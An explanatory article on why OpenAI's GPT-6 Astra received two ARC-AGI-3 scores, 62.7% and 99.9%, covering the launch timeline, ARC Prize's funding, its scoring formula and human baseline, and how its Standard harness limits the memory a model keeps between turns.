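# The two ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%

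## What happened on 3 September 2026?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an AI model called GPT-6 Astra and gave its score on a test called ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. The same afternoon ARC Prize, the small nonprofit behind the test, published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The test consists of simple turn-based computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things.

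Both scores come from the same model playing the same unpublished games. They differ because ARC Prize used different software to run the model. Among other things, this software determines how much of its earlier working the model can still use when it makes its next move.

ARC Prize tested Astra in two setups and published both scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in a post on 3 September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, also reports that ARC Prize ran the model twice, but its headline could give the impression that OpenAI claimed 99.9% and an independent tester then found 62.7%. TNW calls the higher-scoring setup OpenAI's. The features in it are OpenAI's, but ARC Prize ran it and documents both setups in its own public code repository.

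### The order of events

OpenAI held a closed briefing for reporters before the release, so the public had not yet seen either of ARC Prize's scores. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, and Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, very roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, though OpenAI and ARC Prize define it differently. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a third account, from the trade site The New Stack, which has the same closing line and also puts the briefing before the launch.

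Reporters had OpenAI's launch materials in advance too, and those gave a third ARC-AGI-3 score, 98.6%. Franzen's article reported that score when it was published at 2 p.m. US Eastern time, the planned release time. It also included OpenAI's note that Astra had run with OpenAI's own software, and warned that comparison with other models was therefore not straightforward.

Forlini (2026) reconstructed the events for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, partly from archived copies of OpenAI's page. OpenAI published its announcement shortly after 2 p.m. and then took it down. When explaining the removal to Fortune, OpenAI first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, except that it had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. At 3:32 p.m., OpenAI posted a link to the announcement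 on X, but the link returned an error.

Seven minutes later, at 3:39 p.m., ARC Prize posted its own results on X. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post, which reported 63% on ARC-AGI-3 and 99% "via a new provider adapter harness". At 3:50 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the link to the announcement again and mentioned "a little snag". Forlini still got the error and did not see the page load properly until about an hour later.

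ARC Prize published both scores while many readers still could not open OpenAI's page. This timing matters for the false story above because it means the lower score was not a correction found after OpenAI had made headlines.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between better models. The announcement omits the 62.7% score, but a footnote says Astra ran with OpenAI's "responses API harness", which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and, according to OpenAI, does not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. When Fortune asked about the figures, OpenAI pointed to ARC Prize's assessment, which gave 99.9% in the more powerful setup and 63% in the standard one.

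OpenAI probably replaced 98.6% with 99.9% because the second figure is Astra's highest score at any reasoning setting. ARC Prize's table gives separate results for six settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra scored 98.6% at the highest setting and 99.9% two settings below it. OpenAI states that its published scores are "the maximum at any effort", so by that rule it should publish 99.9%. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation. A spokesperson told Forlini only that adjustments between a draft and a final version are normal.

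Other versions of these numbers have been published, but none comes from a further test. ARC Prize's post on X gives the same two results without decimals, as 63% and 99%. Forlini writes 99.99% where OpenAI's page has 99.9%. TNW noticed that François Chollet, one of ARC Prize's founders, gave the lower score as 66% in his own post, while the published table has 62.7%.

Some of the press reported the scores accurately that day. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the 62.7% and explained the 99.9% in the next sentence. TNW later admitted that its launch coverage had reported the 99.9% without mentioning the setup. Few outsiders could have checked either score that afternoon, because OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over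 the coming days".

### Who ARC Prize is

OpenAI needs little introduction. ARC Prize does, because both scores rest on its work.

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize. Chollet created Keras, a widely used programming library for building AI systems, and in 2019 published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the first ARC test. Knoop co-founded the software company Zapier. Greg Kamradt, the president, runs the organisation. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* dates the founding to April 2024, while *ARC Prize Foundation*, a short profile by AI Engineer, says that a prize competition started in 2024 and the nonprofit grew out of it in 2025.

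In its first year, the founders' side paid for everything, and ARC Prize described itself as a "small, self-funded team". Outside donors followed, and in November 2025 ARC Prize announced that five AI labs were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3, then still in development. The sums are modest for the industry. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, a donor page from March 2026, listed Google at $100,000 and a number of individuals and smaller companies at $50,000 or less. The larger gifts in AI Engineer's profile are $2 million from Ndea, the AI lab Chollet and Knoop started together, and $1 million from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

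ARC Prize grades AI labs and also takes money from AI labs, so it has rules for handling the conflict. Sponsors get no privileged access to the unpublished games and no say over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab's models. A panel of three academics (Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra) reviews the testing policy, though not each individual result. This is ARC Prize's own account of its conduct, and a suspicious reader may discount it somewhat. But xAI and Google compete with OpenAI, so it is hard to see how their money would tilt a result in OpenAI's favour.

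ARC Prize took part in the launch as well as testing the model. OpenAI's announcement quoted Kamradt, who called Astra the best model that ARC Prize had ever tested. ARC Prize also had a full table of results ready within two hours of the planned release, so it must have had access to the model beforehand. None of this was hidden, and ARC Prize's policy provides for tests of unreleased models. In December 2024 ARC Prize had also tested o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the first ARC test, and Kamradt had announced the result on OpenAI's livestream.

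### The terms needed to read the two scores

A **model** is the trained program itself, an enormous collection of numbers, set by training, that turns input text into output text. In both setups, ARC Prize used Astra as OpenAI supplied it and did no training of its own. A model has no memory between one request and the next. If its fortieth move in a game should depend on what happened at the twelfth, the input for the fortieth must include some record of the twelfth.

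Models read and write in **tokens**, short pieces of text that are often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Tokens are also the unit of billing. OpenAI charges $10 for every million tokens that go into Astra and $50 for every million that come out, so a reply of about 750 words, or roughly a thousand tokens, costs five cents. Playing the games takes vastly more than that. At list prices, the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098 and the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. (ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 on any single run. Its post about Astra does not explain the exception.)

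The **context window** is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It is large but finite, and these games can be long. One of the Astra recordings that ARC Prize cites goes past frame 700. When the record of a game outgrows the space available for it, the surrounding software can drop the oldest part or replace the record with a condensed version, a step AI companies call compaction.

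Much of that record can be **private reasoning**, the text in which a model like Astra works through a problem before it gives its visible reply. This can include what it has noticed, what it might try and why the last attempt failed. OpenAI does not show this text to the tester, and ARC Prize calls it the "opaque reasoning state (which we don't see)". The text can still remain available to the model on later turns, and a good part of the argument over the two scores is about whether a test should allow that.

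**Reasoning effort** sets how much of this working-through the model does. Astra's settings are none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. ARC Prize tested all six in each of its two setups, which gave twelve results. The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are the best from each setup, reached at max and high effort respectively.

ARC Prize accessed Astra through an **API** (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and never had a copy of the model on its own machines. The tester's program sends the state of the game to OpenAI's computers, which send back the model's answer. The API also has optional settings for developers, such as keeping the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. Because the unpublished games pass through OpenAI's systems, ARC Prize requires every provider to agree not to retain the data.

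The tester runs a program called the **harness**, which presents the game to the model, passes the model's chosen action back, and controls what the model keeps from earlier turns. ARC Prize calls its minimal version the Standard harness and the version with OpenAI's features the Provider Adapter.

Suppose a candidate could take the same exam in either of two rooms, and each question builds on the ones before it. In the first room, the invigilator takes away her scratch paper after every question, so she keeps only what she wrote in her answer booklet. In the second, she keeps her scratch paper too, and can replace it with a condensed version when the pile gets too big for the desk. It would not be surprising if her marks differed between the rooms. Astra scored 62.7% under conditions like those in the first room and 99.9% under conditions like those in the second.

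People disagree about whether each score measures Astra under the conditions that ARC Prize sets for every company's models or Astra equipped the way OpenAI intends it to be used. They also disagree about which claims each score supports, especially the claims that Astra had beaten the models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic and that the "AGI era" had begun.

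## What does ARC-AGI-3 test, and how is it scored?

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games, which ARC Prize calls environments. ARC Prize released the test in March 2026 and described its design in a technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player's score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it takes, compared with people who were also playing for the first time.

### What the player sees and does

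Every environment appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player takes an action and the grid changes, sometimes with a short animation. Then nothing moves until the player acts again, so reflexes do not matter.

The player has only a few possible actions. ARC Prize's developer documentation lists four direction keys, a fifth key whose effect differs between environments (it might rotate an object, for example), a click on any cell, and undo. Many environments use only some of these. The player can see which actions are available, but not which cells respond to a click. The player can also reset, which restarts the current level and counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). After a game over, the player can only reset.

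ARC Prize's prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and that it must reply with an action. The model has to work out everything else, including what the objects on the grid are and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that human testers got the same information.

The environment bp35 is an example. (Environments have four-character codes because descriptive names could give hints.) In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) catalogued the hidden rules of all 25 published environments and recorded people thinking aloud as they played. In bp35, pressing left moves the player's figure one cell left unless a solid block is in the way, as most people would guess. But gravity can also pull upwards, and clicking on a green support removes it. One participant thought an object was a teleport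 pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and gave up the idea when the game reacted differently.

Other environments work differently. ARC Prize describes ls20 as a map on which the player must change a symbol until it matches a target and then bring it there. In vc33, the player shifts volume between several objects until each reaches a set height, with no figure to steer.

Each environment has a fixed sequence of levels. ARC Prize requires at least six, and the published environments have between six and ten each. *Schema* (2026) gives a total of 183. The first level is deliberately easy and serves as a wordless tutorial. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones and often add more. In vc33, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. In a study by Liu and colleagues, participants took about 950 actions on average to complete an environment,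 though the researchers had asked them to describe their thoughts in detail rather than to finish quickly.

### What the games are meant to measure

ARC Prize designed the environments to test four abilities:

- Exploration: getting information by acting, since the game offers none in advance.
- Modelling: turning what has happened so far into an account of the rules that predicts what will happen next.
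- Goal-setting: deciding what to aim for when nobody has named a goal.
- Planning and execution: finding a series of actions that leads to the goal, and correcting it when something goes wrong.

ARC Prize does not score these abilities separately. If a model gets stuck on level 3, one would have to watch the recording to tell whether it misunderstood the rules or chose the wrong goal.

ARC Prize also requires the environments to rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic understanding of the world that people have without special training. It covers objects that persist and collide, simple geometry such as symmetry or inside and outside, everyday physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals of their own. The environments may not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The aim is to test what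 players can work out, without giving an advantage to those who know more.

For the same reason, each environment should differ from existing video games and from the other environments. By ARC Prize's check, two environments are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

However, it is difficult to keep everything familiar out of the games. Liu and colleagues found comparisons with things outside the game in 37 of 144 successful human plays. AI players made such comparisons too. One likened lf52 to peg solitaire, and another likened ft09 to the puzzle Lights Out. Noticing a resemblance doesn't solve a game and can mislead the player, as the supposed Mario pipe did, but a model that has read about thousands of puzzles probably starts with some useful guesses.

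ARC Prize wants the difficulty to come from reasoning rather than perception. But people see a coloured picture, while a model may receive the grid as text, with a number for each colour. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in different formats. The model took 200 to 300 actions with the raw numbers and never reached the goal. When given a picture, it reached the goal in 12 to 24 actions, against a human baseline of about 10. This was a single trial on one level, so it is weak evidence about the whole test. ARC Prize disputes that the format holds models back, arguing that models with a handcrafted strategy have solved environments in the same format.

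### The three sets and their difficulty

ARC Prize divides the 135 environments into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 in the **public set**, and developers can download them, study them and train models on them. ARC Prize therefore keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. It also released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human games, to show how little such a score can mean.

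ARC Prize tests commercial models on the **semi-private set**, which contains 55 unpublished environments. Both of Astra's scores come from this set. It is only "semi" private because games sent to a company's model could leak. ARC Prize reserves another 55 environments, the **fully private set**, for its prize competition, in which programs run without an internet connection.

ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which environments are harder. In the technical paper, dated 20 April 2026, it wrote that the public set is intentionally easier for both people and AI, and that the private environments are significantly more difficult. But in its testing policy, it writes that the public set is harder than the semi-private set and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set. It builds this expectation into a rule that an outside submission's scores on the two sets may differ by no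 more than 15 percentage points.

ARC Prize does not explain the reversal in its policy. It revised 15 of the public environments on 14 April, but the paper that calls the public set easier is dated later. Another passage of the policy fits the paper's view better. In it, ARC Prize says a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores could be a sign that the semi-private games have leaked. A leak would raise semi-private scores, so it would narrow the gap only if those scores were lower before the leak.

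OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The public set was apparently easier for that model, although it may also have seen the published games in training. It is therefore risky to compare one model's public score with another model's semi-private score. This doesn't affect the gap between Astra's two scores, because both come from the same set.

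### How the score works

The score is called RHAE (pronounced "ray"), which stands for Relative Human Action Efficiency. It counts only actions in the game, so a model can write pages of reasoning before each move without lowering its score.

For every level that the player finishes, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions that the player took. Then:

level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

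A player who matches the baseline gets 100%. A player who takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one who takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it wants trial and error to earn little. Without the squaring, a player who took twice as many actions would still get 50%.

Now suppose an environment has *n* levels and the player finishes the first *k*. If *S*₁ is the score for level 1, *S*₂ the score for level 2 and so on, then:

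environment score = min( (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) )

The second fraction is a weighted average in which the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. Early levels are easy and can sometimes be solved by luck. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. The first fraction caps the score according to how many levels the player finished. A player who solves four levels out of five cannot score more than 10/15, or 66.7%.

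The total score is the plain average over all environments in the set:

total score = (sum of the environment scores) / (number of environments)

Sources differ on how the 1.15 cap applies to the level score. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, says that the ratio is squared and that a level can earn at most 1.15. The changelog in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* also gives the cap as 115%. *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), both by researchers who used the official scoring program, describe the same rule. The formula in ARC Prize's technical paper instead caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a level score of up to 1.15², or about 132%. The paper's own text also gives 115% as the maximum, so the formula is almost certainly a mistake. With the cap at 115%, a player gets the full bonus by using about 7% fewer actions than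 the baseline.

### A worked example

Suppose an environment has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. (Real environments have at least six levels, but ARC Prize also uses five in its examples.) An AI solves the first four levels in 8, 10, 20 and 10 actions, and does not solve the fifth.

| Level | Weight | Actions | (10 / actions)² | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
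| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | unsolved | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.90. Dividing that by the total weight of 15 gives an environment score of 52.7%. This is below the 66.7% ceiling for four finished levels, so the ceiling doesn't change the score. The formula printed in the technical paper would give 53.8%.

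The AI lost far more by failing level 5 than by playing level 3 badly. Solving level 5 in 10 actions would have raised its score to 86%, whereas solving level 3 in 10 actions would have raised it only to the ceiling of 66.7%.

*Witness* (2026) explains that a player can make up for solving one level inefficiently by playing others well, but cannot make up for leaving a level unsolved. Suppose the AI needed 15 actions on level 3 and 9 on each of the other four. The bonuses on those four would more than cover the loss on level 3, so the environment score would be 100%. ARC Prize is therefore not quite right to say that a score of 100% means matching the human baseline on every level.

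The ceiling also means that two players can both score 100% even if one needed half as many actions as the other. *Tycho* (2026) therefore gives action counts alongside the scores.

The 99.9% score means that Astra must have finished every level of every game in that run, unless some of the unpublished environments are much longer than the public ones. By the same arithmetic, missing only the last level of a ten-level environment would remove 10/55 of that environment's score and lower the total over 55 environments by about 0.3 points. The loss would be greater in a shorter environment. The 62.7% score doesn't show whether Astra finished every level, because unfinished levels and wasted actions can both produce it.

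### The cut-off

To limit the cost of runs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. In the example, that limit would be 50 actions per level. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible, because a player who needs five times the baseline earns only 4% for the level.

A slow start can lower the score by much more than 4% of one level if the cut-off ends the game, as the paper's wording implies. Levels come in a fixed order, so a model that runs out of actions on one level would never reach the later ones. Suppose the AI in the example needed 60 actions to understand level 1 and then matched the baseline on the other four. It would score 93.5% without the cut-off, but zero with it. This is an extreme case, and first levels are supposed to be easy.

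### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The technical paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. ARC Prize's post on the human data gives 458 participants and does not explain the difference. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants could try each environment only once, for up to 30 minutes. They received between $115 and $140 for taking part and another $5 for each environment they solved, so the pay rewarded solving an environment but not using fewer actions.

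ARC Prize planned for ten people to try each environment, and considered an environment for the test only if at least two of them had completed all of its levels. For each level, it set the baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level. When an even number of people finished, it used the higher of the two middle counts, so with four finishers the baseline was the third-lowest count.

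The scoring rules were stricter when the test came out in March. The baseline was the second-best of about ten players, as The Decoder reported, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April after finding a level on which an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach. It had also seen players comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%. According to ARC Prize, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. But ARC Prize also revised 15 of the public environments, as *OPINE-World* (2026) notes, so public-set scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. Both of Astra's scores use the newer rules.

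### Why the average person does not score 100%

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the environments. This means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's own records show that most attempts at the public set failed, with 145 of 342 plays (42%) reaching the end. All 10 people who tried the environment r11l solved it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

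People who give up partway miss the later levels, which have the highest weights. ARC Prize also leaves them out of the baseline for those levels, counting only people who finished the level. On the last level of bp35, it compares a model with only the two people who completed it. It excludes the other twelve, including four who reached that level but did not finish it. The "median human" for later levels is therefore the median of a fairly successful group.

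People who finish every level often score below 100%. By definition, about half of those who complete a level need at least as many actions as the baseline, and the squaring increases the penalty for extra actions. Someone who solves every level but takes 15 actions wherever the baseline is 10 scores 44%.

ARC Prize does not give an average human score in the paper or in its post on the human data. In a comment on the paper, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between "100%" for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize published its rules and anyone can see how it arrived at the baseline. But momom2 is right that the 100% follows from how ARC Prize defined human performance, and that it is a poor guide to how people do on average.

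OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48%. It did not show the calculation, and it has an interest in a low human score, which makes its models look better. The figure is still plausible, because fewer than half of the recorded plays reached the end.

If it is roughly right, even Astra's lower score of 62.7% is above the average tester's. The comparison is loose because the human records ARC Prize has released cover the public set, while Astra's score comes from the semi-private set.

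## How does ARC Prize's Standard harness test a model?

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. On every turn, this harness sends the model a record of the game so far, up to a maximum length. The record includes the model's visible replies but none of its private reasoning.

### One turn, step by step

Before the first move, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. The version in *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's technical paper, is five sentences long. It tells the model to win and to reply with an action, and it says that the harness will execute the last action in the reply. The final sentence, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," is the only one about memory. The prompt doesn't mention that the model's private reasoning won't be carried over.

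Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The harness sends the current frame (the 64 by 64 grid) as text, with the number of the level. If the last action set off an animation, there are several frames.
2. The model reasons privately, for a longer or shorter time depending on its effort setting.
3. The model writes a visible reply. This must contain an action and can also contain notes.
4. The harness finds the action in the reply and passes it to the game, which returns the next frame.
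5. The harness adds the visible reply and the new frame to the record. It drops the private reasoning.
6. If the record is now longer than 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

Steps 5 and 6 follow OpenAI's July 2026 description. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the model can reply in ordinary text that includes the name of an available action, or in a structured format with exactly one action. For a click, it also gives two coordinates from 0 to 63. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness tries again. These retries don't count as actions, so they don't lower the score.

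Suppose that on turn 12 a model works out in its private reasoning that a block only moves when the player stands next to a wall, and then replies with just the name of an action. On turn 13 it can see which action it took, but not why. If it had written the rule in its reply, it could read the rule on later turns until the harness deleted that message. To keep the rule for longer, it would have to write it down again.

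Astra wrote such notes. ARC Prize quotes one from frame 708 of the game wa30: "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It records that the player is at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

ARC Prize often can't see the private reasoning either. Its May 2026 paper *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why the two models failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had returned no reasoning in the default tests, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. The official score did not come from that mode.

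### How much of a game fits in the record

A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, 175,000 characters are enough for 42 frames (175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 42.7), even with a line break after every row.

This is an upper limit, because the model's replies also take up space and an animation can use several frames for one action. If the harness puts a space or comma between the cells, only about 21 frames fit.

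Many games are much longer than that. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33 alone, so even a model that plays as efficiently as they do would lose its first frames of the level before finishing it. By frame 708 of wa30, at least 666 earlier frames would be gone, or 94% of the game. (This assumes that the recording comes from the Standard harness, as ARC Prize's remarks about Astra's notes suggest.)

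The current frame still shows the board, so the model mostly loses what it learned along the way, such as a rule it discovered or a plan that failed. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested how much such losses matter. He gave gpt-6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model, artificial tasks in which it had to use a fact from much earlier. It always succeeded with the full history. When the record dropped the oldest turns, it still always succeeded if it could look the fact up again, but otherwise it succeeded in 7.5% of cases, about as often as by guessing among the ten options.

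ARC-AGI-3 probably lies between these two cases. A player can often rediscover a forgotten rule by experimenting, but every experiment uses actions, and the score depends on the square of the action count.

The harness sets the limit of 175,000 characters, and many current models could take in more. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern models can handle a million tokens or more, although this is expensive and performance can suffer as the text grows.

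Even with the existing limit, each move is fairly expensive because the harness resends the whole record every time. OpenAI's models use about one token per character for these grids, so at Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, a full record costs about $1.75 per move before any discount.

AI companies give a large discount on text that repeats the start of an earlier request. But when the harness deletes the oldest messages, the start changes and much of the discount is lost. In Lencevicius's artificial tasks, 94% of the input qualified for the discount when the model kept its full history, but only 48% did when the oldest turns were dropped.

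### Which version ARC Prize used for Astra

ARC Prize publishes its harness code, but it did not specify in its post about Astra which version it used. Lencevicius worked with the version dated 21 September 2026, 18 days after ARC Prize published Astra's scores. That version sends back only the visible text and deletes the oldest turns beyond 175,000 characters. OpenAI had described the same two features in July, so they almost certainly applied to Astra.

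The September version of the prompt contains a sentence that begins "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply", which is missing from the version in the April paper. So ARC Prize began explicitly inviting models to take notes sometime between 20 April and 21 September.

It is unclear whether Astra's prompt included this sentence. ARC Prize wrote on 3 September that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward "notes it chooses to keep". That would fit the newer prompt but doesn't prove that Astra was tested with it.

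When Lencevicius added the sentence in the hardest of his artificial tasks, the success rate rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. If Astra was given the sentence and the models tested in the spring were not, their scores are not quite comparable, even though they nominally come from the same harness. But the sentence is very unlikely to explain most of the difference, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring and Astra scored 62.7%.

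### The rest of the protocol

ARC Prize gives every model the same prompt and no tools. It turns off code execution by default, and it turns off web search because searches could leak the unpublished games. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that ARC Prize cannot check whether a company's own systems use tools behind the API.

ARC Prize usually tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort, as it did with Astra. However, it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at the "high" setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes this to a short testing window. If a model doesn't produce complete results, ARC Prize marks the missing games as incorrect.

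Each score comes from a single run over 55 games. Averaging across the games evens out some of the luck, but probably not all of it. Fox and colleagues ran models on the public games more than once and found significant differences between runs for most models.

With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5% at "low". The harness may have caused this odd result, because a model that does no private reasoning can only think in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize's post does not discuss this, and with one run per setting it is hard to rule out chance.

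A panel of outside academics reviews ARC Prize's testing policy. The panel had four members when ARC Prize announced it in November 2025 and now has three. Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA, is no longer listed. ARC Prize originally assigned the panel to audit the testing method, but the current policy describes the panel's work as a high-level review.

ARC Prize calculates the cost of a run from the company's public price list, so the figure is what an ordinary customer would pay. ARC Prize itself may pay less, because it accepts free API credits, including from AI labs. It says that it discloses these credits.

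### The $10,000 limit

All twelve of Astra's runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy, so neither the 62.7% nor the 99.9% score would exist if ARC Prize had enforced it. The runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, and the six with the Standard harness cost $240,167 in total.

ARC Prize has not published an explanation. Its policy still contained the limit in November, and on 9 September its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still had a note that it only shows systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

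The $10,000 limit is probably left over from earlier tests, which were cheaper to run. It was already in place when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's announcement, which gave a score of 75.7% at the limit and 87.5% for a version with 172 times as much computing power. So ARC Prize had published a result from above the limit before, but it said so at the time. By April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* put the cost of testing a strong reasoning model at tens of thousands of dollars, which is over the limit.

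The broken limit is a flaw in ARC Prize's record-keeping. It is no reason to doubt the scores, since ARC Prize published the cost next to each one.

### Why ARC Prize chose a minimal setup

ARC Prize wants to know how well a model handles problems nobody has prepared it for. It compares the model to a person visiting its testing centre for the first time, who gets no strategy advice or tools. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should not need them either. A minimal setup also makes it easier to compare companies, because none of them has a specially built harness.

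The danger that ARC Prize has in mind is overfitting, which means doing well on a test through preparation that doesn't help with anything else. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds:

- **Task-specific overfitting** is preparation for particular games. A developer might train a model on the 25 public games, or build a harness after studying them, and then report its score on those same games. The program that gets 100% by replaying human games is an extreme example.
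- **Domain-specific overfitting** is preparation for this type of game in general. A developer might train a model on thousands of artificial lookalikes, or write strategies for such games into the harness.

Keeping games secret protects against the first kind but much less against the second. A harness with good advice about exploring grid games would help on unpublished games too, so part of the score would reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote the advice.

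The Standard harness removes such advice, but it can't remove what a model learned in training. ARC Prize believes that AI models had already been trained on large amounts of material resembling its first two tests, whether or not their developers intended this. It gives the example of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct colours for the numbers in a task in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. If a company trained a model on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, the model would keep that advantage in the Standard harness.

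### The Duke University experiment

ARC Prize supports its choice with an experiment from before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers could not see while building them.

A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write and run Python code to search the record of its actions for what it needed. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people take.

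On the wider set, *ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

| Game | No added harness | Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| tr87 (a variant) | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| bp35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ARC Prize concludes that the text format doesn't hold models back. This is only partly convincing, because the Duke harness let the model process the text with code, while in the Standard harness the model has to read the grid unaided.

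The two results don't show the other conclusion, that specially built harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI because success on games their developers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. According to the paper, the researchers had worked on neither tr87 nor bp35, so the 97.1% on tr87 was a success on a game that was new to them. The failure on bp35 shows that the harness didn't help on every game, but bp35 is also hard for people.

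An average over all the games that the researchers had not seen would be better evidence, and the paper doesn't give one. (The same team's later harness took Opus 4.6 to 42.4% on the whole public set, according to Fox and colleagues.)

The experiment shows that the software around a model can determine whether it fails a game completely or plays it almost perfectly. This gives ARC Prize a good reason to keep human-written strategies out of its official scores. It also means that a score of zero in a minimal setup doesn't prove the model can't solve the game.

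The experiment is very weak evidence about general-purpose memory features, because ARC Prize tested neither of the two that OpenAI later switched on, which keep a model's private reasoning and condense long conversations. The Duke harness added code execution and a way to search old moves at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain on tr87 came from better memory. Its creators had also designed it for ARC-AGI-3, whereas OpenAI offers its memory features to all developers for any task.

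In the same paper, ARC Prize calls context management "a central challenge" of the test and warns that a simple rolling window of past frames quickly fills a model's context. The Standard harness nevertheless uses a rolling window. ARC Prize also predicts that the best general ideas from third-party harnesses will end up in the AI companies' own products.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet later ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general-purpose API settings that are open to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. By that standard, OpenAI's two settings are allowed and the Duke harness is not.

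## What did OpenAI's harness change?

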